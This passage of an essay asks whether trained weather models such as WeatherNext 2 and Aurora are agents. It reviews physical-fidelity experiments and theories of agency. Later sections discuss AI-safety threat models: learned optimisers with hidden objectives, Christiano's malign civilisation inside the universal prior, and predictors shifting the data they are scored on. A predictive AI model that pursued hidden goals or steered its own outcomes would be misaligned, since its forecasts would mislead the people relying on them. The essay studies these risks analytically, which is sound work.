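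Suppose the short forecast gives a temperature of 14 degrees at nine in the morning, the physical model warms the air by 3 degrees before noon, and a thermometer reads 19 degrees at noon. Starting from 14 leads to 17, which is 2 degrees below the reading. Starting from 16 matches the reading but is 2 degrees away from the short forecast. If both sources usually have errors of about one degree, each choice has a penalty of 2. Starting from 15 is one degree off from both sources and has a penalty of 1, the lowest possible. For the whole atmosphere, the software can't try every state, so it repeatedly works out which small changes to the starting state would lower the penalty.

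4D-Var meets the definition of an optimiser almost perfectly, because it has a space of candidates, an explicit objective and a search. Yet meteorologists regard it as a numerical method, and hardly anyone would call it an agent. It would be strange if replacing the physical model in a forecast with a neural network removed agency from weather forecasting, or if the data preparation had contained an agent all along.

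Hubinger and colleagues can answer that they defined optimisers, not agents. They were concerned with networks that learn to search during training and might acquire an objective that differs from the one their developers chose. People wrote the cost function for 4D-Var, so it has no hidden objective. 4D-Var also differs from a chess program because it searches for the most plausible account of what the atmosphere was doing, rather than for a move that will change the game. A search for the most plausible account need not involve preferring any state of the world to another. If researchers found a search for the most plausible next state inside WeatherNext 2, the network would be an optimiser, but its search would resemble 4D-Var's more than a chess program's.

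Search may not be necessary for agency either. AlphaGo's policy network plays without searching, but an opponent still has good reason to treat it as trying to win. A defender of the search criterion would say that the policy network is like the bottle cap, because an earlier process shaped it to produce a result. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most frozen policies.

### Having norms of its own

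In every test so far, people supplied the goal by choosing the loss and writing the cost function. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) argue in *Defining Agency* that a genuine agent must be the source of its own goals, and they set three conditions.

An agent must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by continually rebuilding itself and its membrane. A clock does not mark itself off, because people decide which parts belong to it based on how they use it. If agents also depended on observers to define them, those observers would need other observers to define them, and so on without end.

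The agent must also be an active source of its interactions with the environment, a condition that Barandiaran and colleagues call interactional asymmetry. The condition doesn't require the agent to supply all the energy. The wind carries a gliding bird, but the bird steers with small movements of its wings. Someone who dives from a cliff falls in much the same way as someone who slips, but the diver brought about the fall.

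Finally, the agent must regulate this activity according to norms that it generates or has made its own. Tremors in a person with Parkinson's disease come from an individual and from inside the body, but they aren't actions because they don't serve any norm of the person's. A kitten has a norm, since it needs to stay warm, but when its mother warms it, the activity is the mother's. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, because the swimming comes from the bacterium and helps to keep it alive. Planets can't meet the third condition, because they can't fail to follow the laws of motion.

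WeatherNext 2 meets none of these conditions. People decide whether its four networks count as one model or four, and the model does nothing to prevent them from copying or merging its files. An operator starts every forecast. The forecasts can be wrong, but only by the standards of the people who built and use the model. A real hurricane comes closer to being an individual, because its winds draw moisture from a warm sea and the heat released when that moisture condenses keeps the winds going. But a weakening hurricane doesn't steer towards warmer water the way a bacterium moves towards food.

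The model's norms come from people, but that alone doesn't rule it out as an agent, since a person's norms also come from elsewhere, through evolution, parents and schools. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that a norm can come from society, provided that the individual internalises it and acts on it, and that success or failure affects the individual. The frozen model doesn't meet the last condition, because missing a hurricane doesn't change it. During training, errors do change the weights, but these changes don't help the network to survive. Developers decide when training stops and which version to keep.

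A more serious objection is that the conditions exclude nearly all existing software and robots, including some that pursue goals very effectively. A delivery agent that found its own way around a closed road would not count as an agent, because its owner gave it the destination. Barandiaran and colleagues would accept a non-living, artificial system as an agent if it maintained itself in the right way, but that doesn't much help someone who needs a word for what the delivery agent does now.

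Miehling and colleagues offer a way to keep both ideas by distinguishing autonomy in choosing the means to a given goal from autonomy in choosing the goal. They apply their own definition only to the first. The delivery agent has some autonomy over means. A bacterium has norms of its own, however simple. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) contrasts systems that settle into equilibria with agents, which have goals instead. On that account, a ball in a valley has an equilibrium but no goal. WeatherNext 2 has neither kind of autonomy, since its developers decided what would count as a good forecast and the network does not choose between ways of producing one.

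## Whether trained weather models simulate the atmosphere or only match its statistics

A network could forecast the weather well without having learned how the atmosphere works. It might have learned only which weather maps tend to follow which, as a person can know that a red evening sky often comes before a dry day without knowing why. "Simulator" would then be a poor description of WeatherNext 2. The argument that the model has no goals because it copies a process without goals would also rest on a false premise, since the network wouldn't be copying that process. It might still have no goals, but for a different reason, such as the way training scores its forecasts.

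The crudest kind of matching is to search the archive for a day like today and predict that the same weather will follow. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, mention an older estimate that this method would need about $10^{30}$ years of records. AI models train on about 40 years, so they must do more than look up past weather. It is less clear how well they can forecast kinds of weather that are not in the archive.

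If a network has learned the rules by which the atmosphere changes, it should respond correctly to starting states that nobody has observed. Tiny differences between two starting states should grow at a realistic rate, and the network should forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. A network that had learned only typical sequences would handle invented states badly and forecast unfamiliar extremes as too similar to familiar ones. Researchers can also look inside a network for features that correspond to physical structures such as hurricanes, but this is weaker evidence because a network that only matched patterns well would also need to recognise those structures.

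### Starting from weather that never happened

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Pangu-Weather, an early AI weather model from Huawei, on invented starting states. They began with an average of many seasons, which is smoother than the weather on any real day, and added a disturbance in one place. Physics limits how fast a disturbance can spread in the real atmosphere. Training had not imposed such a limit on the network, so they expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once.

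They had to stop the average state from changing by itself. If $N$ is the network and $\bar{x}$ is the average state, each step of their experiment was

$$x(t+1)=N(x(t))-\big(N(\bar{x})-\bar{x}\big)+f$$

The bracketed term is the change the network would make to the average state in one step. Subtracting it ensures that any movement comes from the disturbance. The term $f$ is a steady heat source, used in one experiment and set to zero in the other three.

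One experiment with Pangu-Weather lowered by 100 metres a pressure surface about five kilometres up, in one area of the North Pacific, without adding the winds that normally accompany such a dip. Real air would rush inwards, and the Earth's rotation would gradually turn it until it circled the low. Pangu-Weather has separately trained versions for different time steps, and their forecasts showed successive stages of this process. After one hour, air was flowing inwards at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, the wind had doubled in speed and turned clockwise. After six hours, it blew almost parallel to the edges of the dip, which had partly filled. On the equator, where the turning effect of the rotation vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

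In another experiment, Hakim and Masanam placed areas of low pressure in the model's tropical Atlantic. Those less than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) deep did not intensify, but deeper ones quickly became hurricanes and moved north-west along a typical path. A disturbance that had grown into a hurricane in moist air decayed when they repeated the run with all the moisture removed. Heating part of the tropics produced waves that spread into higher latitudes over 20 days, and a disturbance over the winter Pacific produced realistic storms and fronts.

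These results are hard to explain as recall, since the archive contains no dry hurricanes and no pressure dips without wind. However, Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier research, not with the same experiments in a physical model. The results therefore show that the network gets the direction and rough timing of these processes right, but they don't show how accurate it is.

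### How small differences grow

AI models did much worse on the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig (2026) report in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that in physical models, tiny differences between starting states grow quickly where moisture condenses in rising air and releases heat. They then spread to larger scales and affect even planet-wide patterns after about two weeks. The smaller the initial difference, the faster it grows, so better measurements bring smaller and smaller gains.

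Their earlier paper, *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), found that such differences grew only slowly in Pangu-Weather. A poster, *AI Weather Models cannot simulate the "Butterfly Effect"*, describes a test of several models. Selz and Craig made five runs with differences a thousandth of the size that ECMWF normally uses, and compared the AI models with ICON, a physical model. None of the AI models reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no accelerated growth, and Selz and Craig traced the accelerated growth in the others to numerical noise.

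Newer probabilistic models do better in some respects. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 50-member ensembles from four such models with ECMWF's physical ensemble over five days. Differences between members moved to larger scales over time, as they should, and grew at a realistic rate at scales of thousands of kilometres. But the models were poor at reproducing the rapid early growth of very small differences.

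The same study also examined how energy moves between scales. In the large-scale atmosphere, energy passes on balance from smaller swirls of air to larger ones. The three purely learned models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS, had about the right amount of wind energy at each scale, but below about 400 kilometres they didn't transfer it correctly to larger scales. In GenCast and AIFS-ENS, energy built up at small scales. NeuralGCM, a hybrid that uses physical equations for large-scale flow and a network for the rest, came closest to transferring energy correctly but had too little of it at small scales.

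This is the best evidence that learned models match some statistics without reproducing the process behind them, but it comes from a single starting date. GenCast and AIFS-ENS use random noise that is unrelated from one place to the next, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this is part of the problem. They did not test WeatherNext 2, whose 32 random numbers affect the whole map together, so it may not have this fault.

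Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that the training data leave out too much. They trained networks to predict the past by swapping the inputs and the targets. One network made useful forecasts for 9.1 days, and another of the same design, trained in reverse, made useful backcasts for 6.5 days. Physical equations can't do this because friction and mixing smooth out differences as time goes forward, so small errors grow uncontrollably when the equations run backwards.

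To find the cause, they used a toy system with 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones, which represent small-scale processes. They trained twelve networks with the same design and loss, half to forecast and half to backcast, on records of the system that varied in completeness. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals behaved like AI weather models. Their forecasts were good, their backcasts were useful, and neither the forecasting nor the backcasting networks showed the butterfly effect. Networks trained on the complete records behaved much more like the true system, in that small errors grew quickly and backcasts blew up, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

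Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its 24-hour version makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version, run continuously, does so for only 2.0 days, but its error growth looks more like the butterfly effect, though Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that it is the real effect. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, so ordinary accumulated error probably accounts for some of its poor performance.

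In their account, a network trained on coarse data learns the average influence of small processes on large ones without tracking the small ones, which improves its forecasts but makes it a less faithful copy of the atmosphere. WeatherNext 2 learns from snapshots six hours apart that leave out individual clouds, so the most it could learn to simulate is how such snapshots follow one another. Its random inputs can't restore the missing processes.

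### Storms stronger than any in the archive

A physical model applies the same equations to a breeze and a violent hurricane, so it doesn't need examples of violent hurricanes. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a learned model needs such examples. They trained versions of FourCastNet, an early Nvidia model, after removing every record in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which excluded storms of roughly Category 3 and above. They tested these versions on 20 storms of Category 5, the highest category, using 51 slightly different starting states for each.

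The versions trained without strong tropical storms underestimated the strength of such storms. Their forecast pressures barely fell below 980 hPa, whereas the real storms' pressures fell below 970 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the network weakened it. These versions still predicted the storms' paths and ordinary weather about as well as a version trained on all the data. Randomly removing the same number of other records did little harm, so the smaller training set did not cause the errors in storm strength.

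The network did much better when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean. When trained without strong Atlantic storms, it could still forecast some of them, apparently by learning from the Pacific. Deep storms at higher latitudes, which get their energy in a different way, didn't help. So the network had learned something about tropical cyclones that applied across oceans, but it couldn't extend that knowledge to storms stronger than any it had trained on. Even the version trained on all storms broke a basic physical balance between wind and pressure within about 200 kilometres of a storm's centre.

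*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined WeatherNext 2's archived forecasts for cyclones in 2025. For about 90 per cent of the 41 storms that could be compared, the model gave more probability to the storm's actual positions than ECMWF's physical ensemble did. But the strongest winds it forecast were too weak. Its storms were similar in intensity to those in ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds, even though the last phase of training had used analyses with stronger storms.

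Chalumeau and colleagues also checked whether stronger winds accompanied lower pressure. On a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship, WeatherNext 2 scored −0.83, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses, even though its training loss penalizes errors in wind and pressure separately. They caution that this doesn't prove the network has learned a physical mechanism. Unlike Sun's test, theirs used a training archive that contained many strong cyclones. They also cite work by Zhang and colleagues, also from 2026, in which physical models outperformed AI models on record-breaking extremes.

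### What the network represents inside

Two networks could forecast the same hurricane in different ways. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, studied the internal representations of GraphCast, which uses 512 numbers to represent the weather at each of about 41,000 points. Individual numbers were hard to interpret, so they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each set of 512 as a combination of at most 32 features from a list of 4,096.

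One of these features was active mainly where there were tropical cyclones. As a cyclone detector, it had an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 means no missed storms and no false alarms. The best single number scored 0.01. A score of 0.48 is far from perfect, but it is good given that points without a cyclone outnumbered points with one by about 10,000 to 1.

MacMillan and Ouellette then changed the strength of this feature during a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida from 2021. The forecast storm grew stronger or weaker with the feature. After moderate changes, the storm kept roughly the same path, faded over land, and kept its wind and pressure in balance. A 50 per cent increase produced an impossible storm. The feature therefore affects the forecast rather than just appearing alongside hurricanes. But the later layers of the network may have corrected the effects of the change, so the balance might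 not come from the feature itself.

Other features seemed to follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data about ice. This is only a correlation, and a feature that followed the polar seasons might look much the same. Some features reflected the layout of the network's own grid rather than anything in the atmosphere. The researchers also repeated the analysis on an untrained copy of GraphCast. Its features varied with the day and the season too, but mostly marked regions of the globe, so the features that follow the weather seem to result from training.

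*The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz et al., 2026) provides evidence that AI models with different designs represent the atmosphere in similar ways. It suggests that these models might be solving physical equations, though not necessarily the ones in conventional models. The similarity makes it less likely that each network has found its own arbitrary shortcut, but it could also come from shared training data, since most of the models learn from ERA5.

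### How faithful a simulator has to be

A model can simulate the atmosphere without reproducing every process in it, as conventional weather models do. The model behind ERA5 has a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres, which is far too coarse to represent individual clouds, so it uses formulas to estimate their combined effect. Many conventional models also leave out sound waves, which have little effect on the weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that an AI model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a physical model.

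A more reasonable standard is that a simulator should respond to changes in its starting state roughly as the real system would, over some range of scales and conditions. Learned weather models probably meet this standard for large-scale weather of the kinds they trained on. The main evidence is the invented-state experiments, though these used an older model than WeatherNext 2. The models do not reliably meet the standard below a few hundred kilometres or for storms of unfamiliar strength. For example, large-scale winds mostly determine a hurricane's path, which AI models forecast well, but its strength depends on small-scale processes near the centre, which they represent less well.

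Conventional models also approximate the atmosphere, but people chose most of those approximations and can say where they are likely to fail. A learned model's limits depend on its training data, and researchers have to find them by experiment.

The premise that WeatherNext 2 copies the atmosphere is partly true. It has probably learned much of the rule governing large-scale weather. Where it falls short, it seems to produce weather that is too weak or too close to its training data. These errors suggest an imperfect copy and give no reason to suspect a goal.

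### Whether any of the results suggest a goal

None of these experiments looked for goals. The closest any of them comes to describing one is a remark by Sun and colleagues that FourCastNet "tries to relax" towards the intensities in its training data. Statistical error explains this behaviour better than a preference for moderate storms does. The limit on intensity changed with the training data, and it largely disappeared when the archive included strong storms from another ocean. Statistical error predicts this dependence on the training data, while a preference would need a separate explanation for each version of the network.

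A forecast storm can look purposeful when someone has chosen its starting state to produce a particular outcome. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, whereas Hurricane Sandy turned west and hit the United States in 2012. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to Fiona's starting state that would make the forecast storm behave like Sandy. They found such changes, and the resulting storm's lowest pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. The search used the desired outcome to choose the starting state, but the weather model only continued from the state it received.

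An experiment could look for the slight incentive to plan ahead that multi-step training creates. Researchers could train one version of WeatherNext 2 with multi-step training and one without, then use a third network to extend both versions' six-hour forecasts to twelve hours. If the forecasts from the multi-step version were less accurate at six hours but led to more accurate ones at twelve, the network might be giving up accuracy in one step to improve the next. Researchers would still have to rule out simpler explanations, such as smoother maps being easier for any network to continue.

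## Whether atmospheric data contain agents

Weather records might contain agents, and if they do, a network trained on them might copy those agents' goals. Some theorists claim that the Earth's climate, together with life, is itself a simple kind of agent. People, who are agents by any definition, also shape the records by warming the air, polluting it and deciding where to measure it.

### The claim that the climate is an agent

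According to the Gaia hypothesis, life alters conditions on Earth for its own benefit. Supporters cite geological evidence that the planet's surface has stayed between 0 and 40 °C for about four billion years, although the young Sun was 20 to 30 per cent weaker than today's.

In *Future climates* (2020), Sergio Rubin and colleagues restated the hypothesis in terms of the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience. On this theory, a living system keeps itself in its normal range of states by minimising free energy, which is roughly how badly its predictions fit what it senses. It can change its predictions or act to make them come true, which the theory calls active inference.

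The theory also requires a statistical boundary, called a Markov blanket, between the system and its surroundings. Suppose heat can enter or leave a sealed room only through the walls. Someone with a complete record of the walls' temperature would learn nothing more about the room from a thermometer in the street. The walls are a Markov blanket between the room and the street. In *Future climates*, the system is the metabolism of all living things, and its surroundings are the sunlight that reaches the ground. The blanket's "sensory" part is changes in global temperature, and its "active" part is changes in the greenhouse effect and in how much sunlight the Earth reflects.

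Rubin, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *An elementary form of agency at planetary-scale*, built a small computer model of this idea. Its four variables are the planet's biomass $\mu$, the carbon dioxide in the air $a$, the surface temperature $s$ and the net incoming sunlight $\eta$. The general scheme for such a system is

$$\dot\mu=f_\mu(s,a,\mu)+\omega_\mu\qquad \dot a=f_a(s,a,\mu)+\omega_a$$

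$$\dot s=f_s(\eta,s,a)+\omega_s\qquad \dot\eta=f_\eta(\eta,s,a)+\omega_\eta$$

A dot means a rate of change, each $f$ is a rule, and each $\omega$ is random noise. The rule for biomass doesn't include sunlight, and the rule for sunlight doesn't include biomass, so each affects the other only through temperature and carbon dioxide.

Rubin and colleagues ran the model 100 times for 200,000 simulated years and discarded the first half of each run. They then fitted a line to estimate sunlight from biomass. On average, the estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with actual sunlight. When biomass no longer affected the carbon cycle, the correlation fell to 0.001. In another experiment, they suddenly raised the surface temperature to 47 °C, and it took about 750 years to return to normal. They interpret the biomass as encoding a belief about sunlight, and the whole system as having an elementary form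 of agency. They describe the model as exploratory because it leaves out clouds and ocean currents.

Even if this interpretation is right, weather models' training data contain hardly any of the supposed agent. That agent consists of life and climate together, and it failed to track sunlight when Rubin and colleagues held the biomass constant, so lifeless air is not an agent by their own test. Biomass also took about 250 years to respond to the sudden heat, whereas AI weather models train on about 40 years of records. WeatherNext 2's grids include temperature but not biomass or carbon dioxide, so they record what the planet supposedly senses but not its supposed beliefs or actions.

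### Whether a statistical boundary shows an agent

The interpretation itself is also doubtful. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two uses of Markov blankets. Statisticians use them to work out which variables they can ignore when estimating another. The paper calls these Pearl blankets, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Supporters of the free energy principle use Markov blankets to mark the physical boundary between an agent and its environment. The paper calls these Friston blankets, after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed the principle. It argues that this second use needs extra philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics can't provide.

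WeatherNext 2 illustrates why a Markov blanket is not enough to identify an agent. Each state in a rollout depends on only the two states before it, so those two states form a Markov blanket between it and everything earlier, but nobody would conclude from this that one day's weather is an agent.

*The Markov blankets of life*, which applies the free energy principle to living systems, accepts that a chain of this kind is a special case of a Markov blanket. It denies that the chain is autonomous, because the chain can't change its relation to the world. The paper adds that a living system also needs a model that extends over time, so that it can select among options. The biosphere in Rubin's model doesn't seem to meet this sensible restriction. Its biomass grows or shrinks according to present conditions, and nothing in the equations compares possible futures.

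Supporters of the theory have replied to Bruineberg and colleagues in ways that weaken the claim about agency. *The empire strikes back* (2021) argues that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same construct in different mathematical settings, and defends an instrumentalist reading of the free energy principle, which treats the principle as a useful way of modelling systems. But a useful description of the climate as an agent doesn't establish that the climate is one. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) argues that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets, in which case having one can't distinguish an agent from a rock.

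Researchers disagree about how easily Markov blankets arise. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) challenges the assumption that a blanket appears wherever two parts of a system have no direct connection. The paper is about systems out of equilibrium, and the Earth is one because sunlight constantly heats it. However, the criticism concerns the traditional version of the theory, in which the parts must be statistically independent in the system's steady state. Rubin and colleagues rely on independence between whole histories, so the criticism may not apply to their argument.

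The correlation between biomass and sunlight has a simpler explanation. Biomass affects carbon dioxide, carbon dioxide affects temperature, and temperature affects how much ice there is to reflect sunlight. Variables in such a loop tend to change together. One could also fit a line that predicts a valley's temperature from the length of its glacier, without attributing a belief to the glacier. Rubin and colleagues answer that their method estimates the uncertainty about sunlight as well as its most likely value, but a regression would also give a margin of error for the valley's temperature.

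Biehl and Virgo identify another difference between this theory and their own. Under the free energy principle, a system's model of its surroundings comes from how those surroundings actually behave, so the model can't be wrong. On this account, the biosphere can't have a false theory of the weather the way a person can, and the possibility of being wrong is part of why it is natural to say that people have beliefs.

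### Hurricanes as near-living things

Weather records contain hurricanes, which have some features of life. A flow of energy can make a non-living system behave in ways that people usually associate with organisms, and some artificial life researchers have suggested studying hurricanes with biologists' methods. *Enactivism and the Origins of Life* (2016) mentions two features that hurricanes share with organisms, precariousness (the possibility of dying) and individuation (the ability to form distinct individuals).

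The same source finds these features in sand dunes, so they are weak evidence of agency. They may still matter for the origin of life, since individuals had to form before any of them could have goals. If hurricanes were agents in some minimal sense, WeatherNext 2 would simulate an agent whenever it forecast one. That would not make the network itself any more of an agent, because a simulator need not share the properties of what it simulates.

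Large-scale winds are even less likely to have goals. *Understanding the Earth as a whole system* (2020) compares the Gaia hypothesis with a thermodynamic account of the planet and uses atmospheric motion as an example of a purely physical process that thermodynamics explains very well.

### What people leave in the record

Human activity has affected the records. Carbon dioxide rose from about 337 parts per million in 1979 to about 425 in 2024, warming the air. A network could learn this gradual warming without any information about who burned the fuel.

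Weekly cycles are more distinctive, because the atmosphere has no obvious natural cycle of exactly seven days. In 2003, Steffen Beirle and colleagues used satellite measurements to study nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from engines and power stations. Over industrial regions of the United States, Europe and Japan, levels were 25 to 50 per cent lower on Sundays than on working days. Jerusalem and Mecca had different weekly patterns, which matched their days of rest.

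The weekly cycle in the weather itself is much smaller, if it exists. Also in 2003, Piers Forster and Susan Solomon compared the day-night temperature difference from Saturday to Monday with that from Wednesday to Friday. At some weather stations the two differed by as much as half a degree. Other researchers have not always reproduced such cycles, and the effect would be easy to miss among ordinary changes in the weather.

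Land use affects the atmosphere too. At night, a city can be several degrees warmer than the countryside around it. But the physical model behind ERA5 doesn't represent cities separately, so the archive includes their warmth only to the extent that nearby measurements correct the model.

People also affect the archive by deciding where to take measurements. Airliners report wind and temperature as they fly, and when airlines grounded most of their flights in spring 2020, the number of these reports fell by half to three-quarters. Where measurements are scarce, data assimilation relies more on the short forecast. A change in travel can therefore change the recorded weather slightly, even if the air stays the same.

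All these are traces of agents, and a trace doesn't have the goals of whoever left it. To simulate people, a weather model would have to reproduce something about how they choose, not only the results of their choices.

### Aurora and the days of the week

Forecasting air pollution is a better test than forecasting weather, because so much pollution depends on what people do. *Aurora* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft model that forecasts both. The model was trained first on over a million hours of weather and climate data, mostly from simulations, and then on records from Europe's Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS), which tracks gases and particles in the air. Over six months of 2022, the model's pollution forecasts were at least as accurate as those of CAMS's physical model on 74 per cent of the measures.

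The pollution version of Aurora receives the time of day, the day of the week and the day of the year, which Bodnar and colleagues added to help with daily cycles and "human behaviour". It also receives another sign of human activity, maps of average human emissions of ammonia, carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide for each month of 2019. The weather version receives the date as the number of hours since the start of 1970, in a form from which a network can learn the time of the week.

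If the days are numbered from $d=0$ for Monday to $d=6$ for Sunday, the input consists of two numbers:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

This places the days at equal distances around a circle, so Sunday is as close to Monday as to Saturday. For nitrogen dioxide, Bodnar and colleagues had Aurora predict the change from 24 hours earlier. The previous day's level is a good first guess on a Thursday but a bad one on a Monday, because the previous day was a Sunday. With the day of the week as an input, the network can learn to forecast a larger rise on Mondays.

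A model can learn a weekly cycle without modelling the people who cause it. Take an imaginary city where the nitrogen dioxide level is 28 on the year's 52 Sundays and on ten public holidays that fall on other days, and 40 on all remaining days. A rule that always forecasts 40 is wrong by 12 on 62 days, giving an average error of about 2.0. Subtracting 12 on Sundays reduces the average error to 0.3, and adding a list of the holidays reduces it to zero. The final rule forecasts every day correctly without representing drivers, their jobs or their reasons for staying at home.

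A model of people would predict better than a calendar when people have a new reason to change their habits. Suppose a government announces on Tuesday that everyone must stay at home from Wednesday. A forecaster who understood why people drive would immediately lower Wednesday's pollution forecast. Aurora has no input that could carry the announcement, so it would presumably forecast a normal Wednesday. It could lower its forecasts only after cleaner air appeared in its starting data. Its training records do include the 2020 lockdowns, and Bodnar and colleagues mention the pandemic response as one reason pollution data are hard to learn from.

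Bodnar and colleagues write both that Aurora "implicitly learns to account for" human factors and that it doesn't explicitly account for them. Both statements would be true of the calendar rule. Aurora did worse than CAMS's model at twelve-hour forecasts of pollution in the lower atmosphere, where human emissions matter most. This may be because Aurora lacks the time-varying emissions data that CAMS's model receives. But the comparison may be unfair to Aurora. CAMS has few measurements of some pollutants near the ground, so the record used for scoring resembles CAMS's own forecasts.

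Aurora therefore seems to reproduce the effects of agents but not the agents themselves. Only examining the network could rule out a more elaborate mechanism, but these results can be explained without one.

### A predictor without limits

Once a much more powerful predictor had learned how pollution varies with the calendar, much of its remaining error about pollution would come from particular decisions, such as when to close a power station for repairs or whether to ban old diesel cars. To improve further, it might have to work out what the people making these decisions want. Some writers on AI safety conclude that any powerful model of the world must model agents, because agents determine so much of what happens in it.

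This argument is much stronger for some forecasts than for others. In a 15-day weather forecast, the growth of small errors in the starting state would hide the effects of most human decisions. But human decisions may affect the amount of carbon dioxide in the air in 2060 more than anything else does.

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a stranger argument, which doesn't depend on what the data are about. It concerns the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. A program $p$ that is $\ell(p)$ bits long gets the weight

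$$w(p)=2^{-\ell(p)}$$

and the prediction is a weighted average of what these programs output next. If one program is ten bits shorter than another, it has 1,024 times the weight.

Suppose the data are temperature readings from Lisbon. One program simulates our universe from the laws of physics and then reads the Lisbon thermometer. The laws might be short, but the program also needs many bits to specify where and when to find the thermometer.

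Another program simulates a different universe with simple laws, in which a civilisation has enormous computing power. Its members realise that someone elsewhere may be using the universal prior to make important decisions, and want to influence them. They work out what data that person has probably seen and write a copy of it somewhere that a short program can easily specify. If their program is shorter, it gets more weight. It would match every past reading from Lisbon, then output whatever suited the civilisation when a decision depended on the output.

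Weather records with no trace of people wouldn't rule out these agents, because the agents are part of a hypothesis about the data rather than part of the data.

The argument makes some large assumptions. The predictor must have unlimited computing power and penalise programs for length but not running time. At least one short program must contain a civilisation that wants to influence strangers and can guess what they have observed. That program must also be shorter than the honest one, which is hard to establish because nobody knows the length of either. Finally, someone must rely on the prediction for a decision that the civilisation cares about.

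Present weather models are far from meeting the first of these assumptions. WeatherNext 2 runs a short, fixed calculation for each step, which is too small to simulate a universe. Its training also adjusts a single network gradually rather than searching through programs and comparing their lengths. A partly simulated civilisation would not improve tomorrow's temperature forecast, so there would be no series of small improvements leading to a complete one.

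### Training only on data without agents

One proposal for building more powerful predictors safely is to keep agents out of the training data. A system that helps develop medical treatments, for example, might need to model only biology and physics. Proving theorems about agents would be riskier, even with purely mathematical data, because it might involve simulating an agent.

Critics of the proposal reply that agents have influenced almost every observation, partly because people choose what to record. The missing aircraft reports of 2020 are a small example. If developers tried to remove all such influence, the model might become unreliable. The proposer had considered adding artificial data to hide signs of human activity, but thought this would probably not work for physics or biology. Leaving agents out of the data also doesn't protect against Christiano's civilisation, and limits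 on computing power are a better defence against it.

Weather data are about as favourable to the proposal as real data can be. Human influence appears in them mostly as slow trends and small regularities, which a network can learn without modelling anyone's goals. Pollution data are less favourable. Even if developers removed the day of the week from Aurora's inputs, the weekly cycle would still be in the records, and the network might infer the day from recent pollution levels.

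Another response is to let a model contain agents but keep them from controlling it. If a simulated person found a flaw in the simulation and used it to affect the output, the output would no longer match the real world. This would be an error, so a sufficiently accurate model should prevent it. Critics answer that some real people already act as though they might be in a simulation, so an accurate simulation would include them and their attempts to influence whoever was running it.

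A model might avoid this problem by predicting what people do without simulating them in detail, just as we can use the sine of an angle without adding up the infinitely many terms of its series. Aurora takes a crude shortcut of this kind by using two numbers for the day of the week instead of simulating millions of commuters. This shortcut gives a bad forecast on the first morning of a lockdown, an error that a model of the commuters might have avoided.

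## Whether a forecast can change what it is scored on

A network trained on data without agents could still come to influence the world if its forecasts affected the records that its developers score it against. It could then lower its loss either by matching the records better or by making them easier to match. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news service that predicts which articles its users will click on. The service can improve its accuracy by learning what its users like or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own data.

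Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is a story about a machine that is supposed only to make predictions but might change the outcomes it predicts. One danger is a self-fulfilling prophecy. If everyone trusts a forecast that a bank will fail, they will withdraw their money and the bank will fail, so the forecast will look accurate. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, a reply by John_Maxwell (2019), suggests that the machine's model of the world might include a well-known predictor without recognising it as the machine itself. Such a machine couldn't reason that its own announcement would make the bank fail. But a training process that keeps whatever scores well could favour such announcements even if nothing inside the machine reasons about them.

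### A tornado forecast that affects the tornado record

Suppose a model forecasts the chance, $p$, that someone will record a tornado in a certain county on a stormy afternoon. Volunteer spotters are more likely to go out when the forecast is high, and they see tornadoes that would otherwise go unrecorded. The chance of a recorded tornado is

$$q=0.2+0.4p$$

The forecast has no effect on the tornadoes themselves, only on how many people are watching for them.

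If the model is trained on records from before the forecasts began, it will forecast 0.2. Once it is in use, the spotters respond to its forecasts and record tornadoes on 28 per cent of afternoons. Retraining on the new records raises the forecast to 0.28, which sends out more spotters and raises the rate to 31.2 per cent. With further retraining, the forecast settles at one third, closing 60 per cent of the remaining gap each round. It settles there because a forecast of one third matches the rate it brings about.

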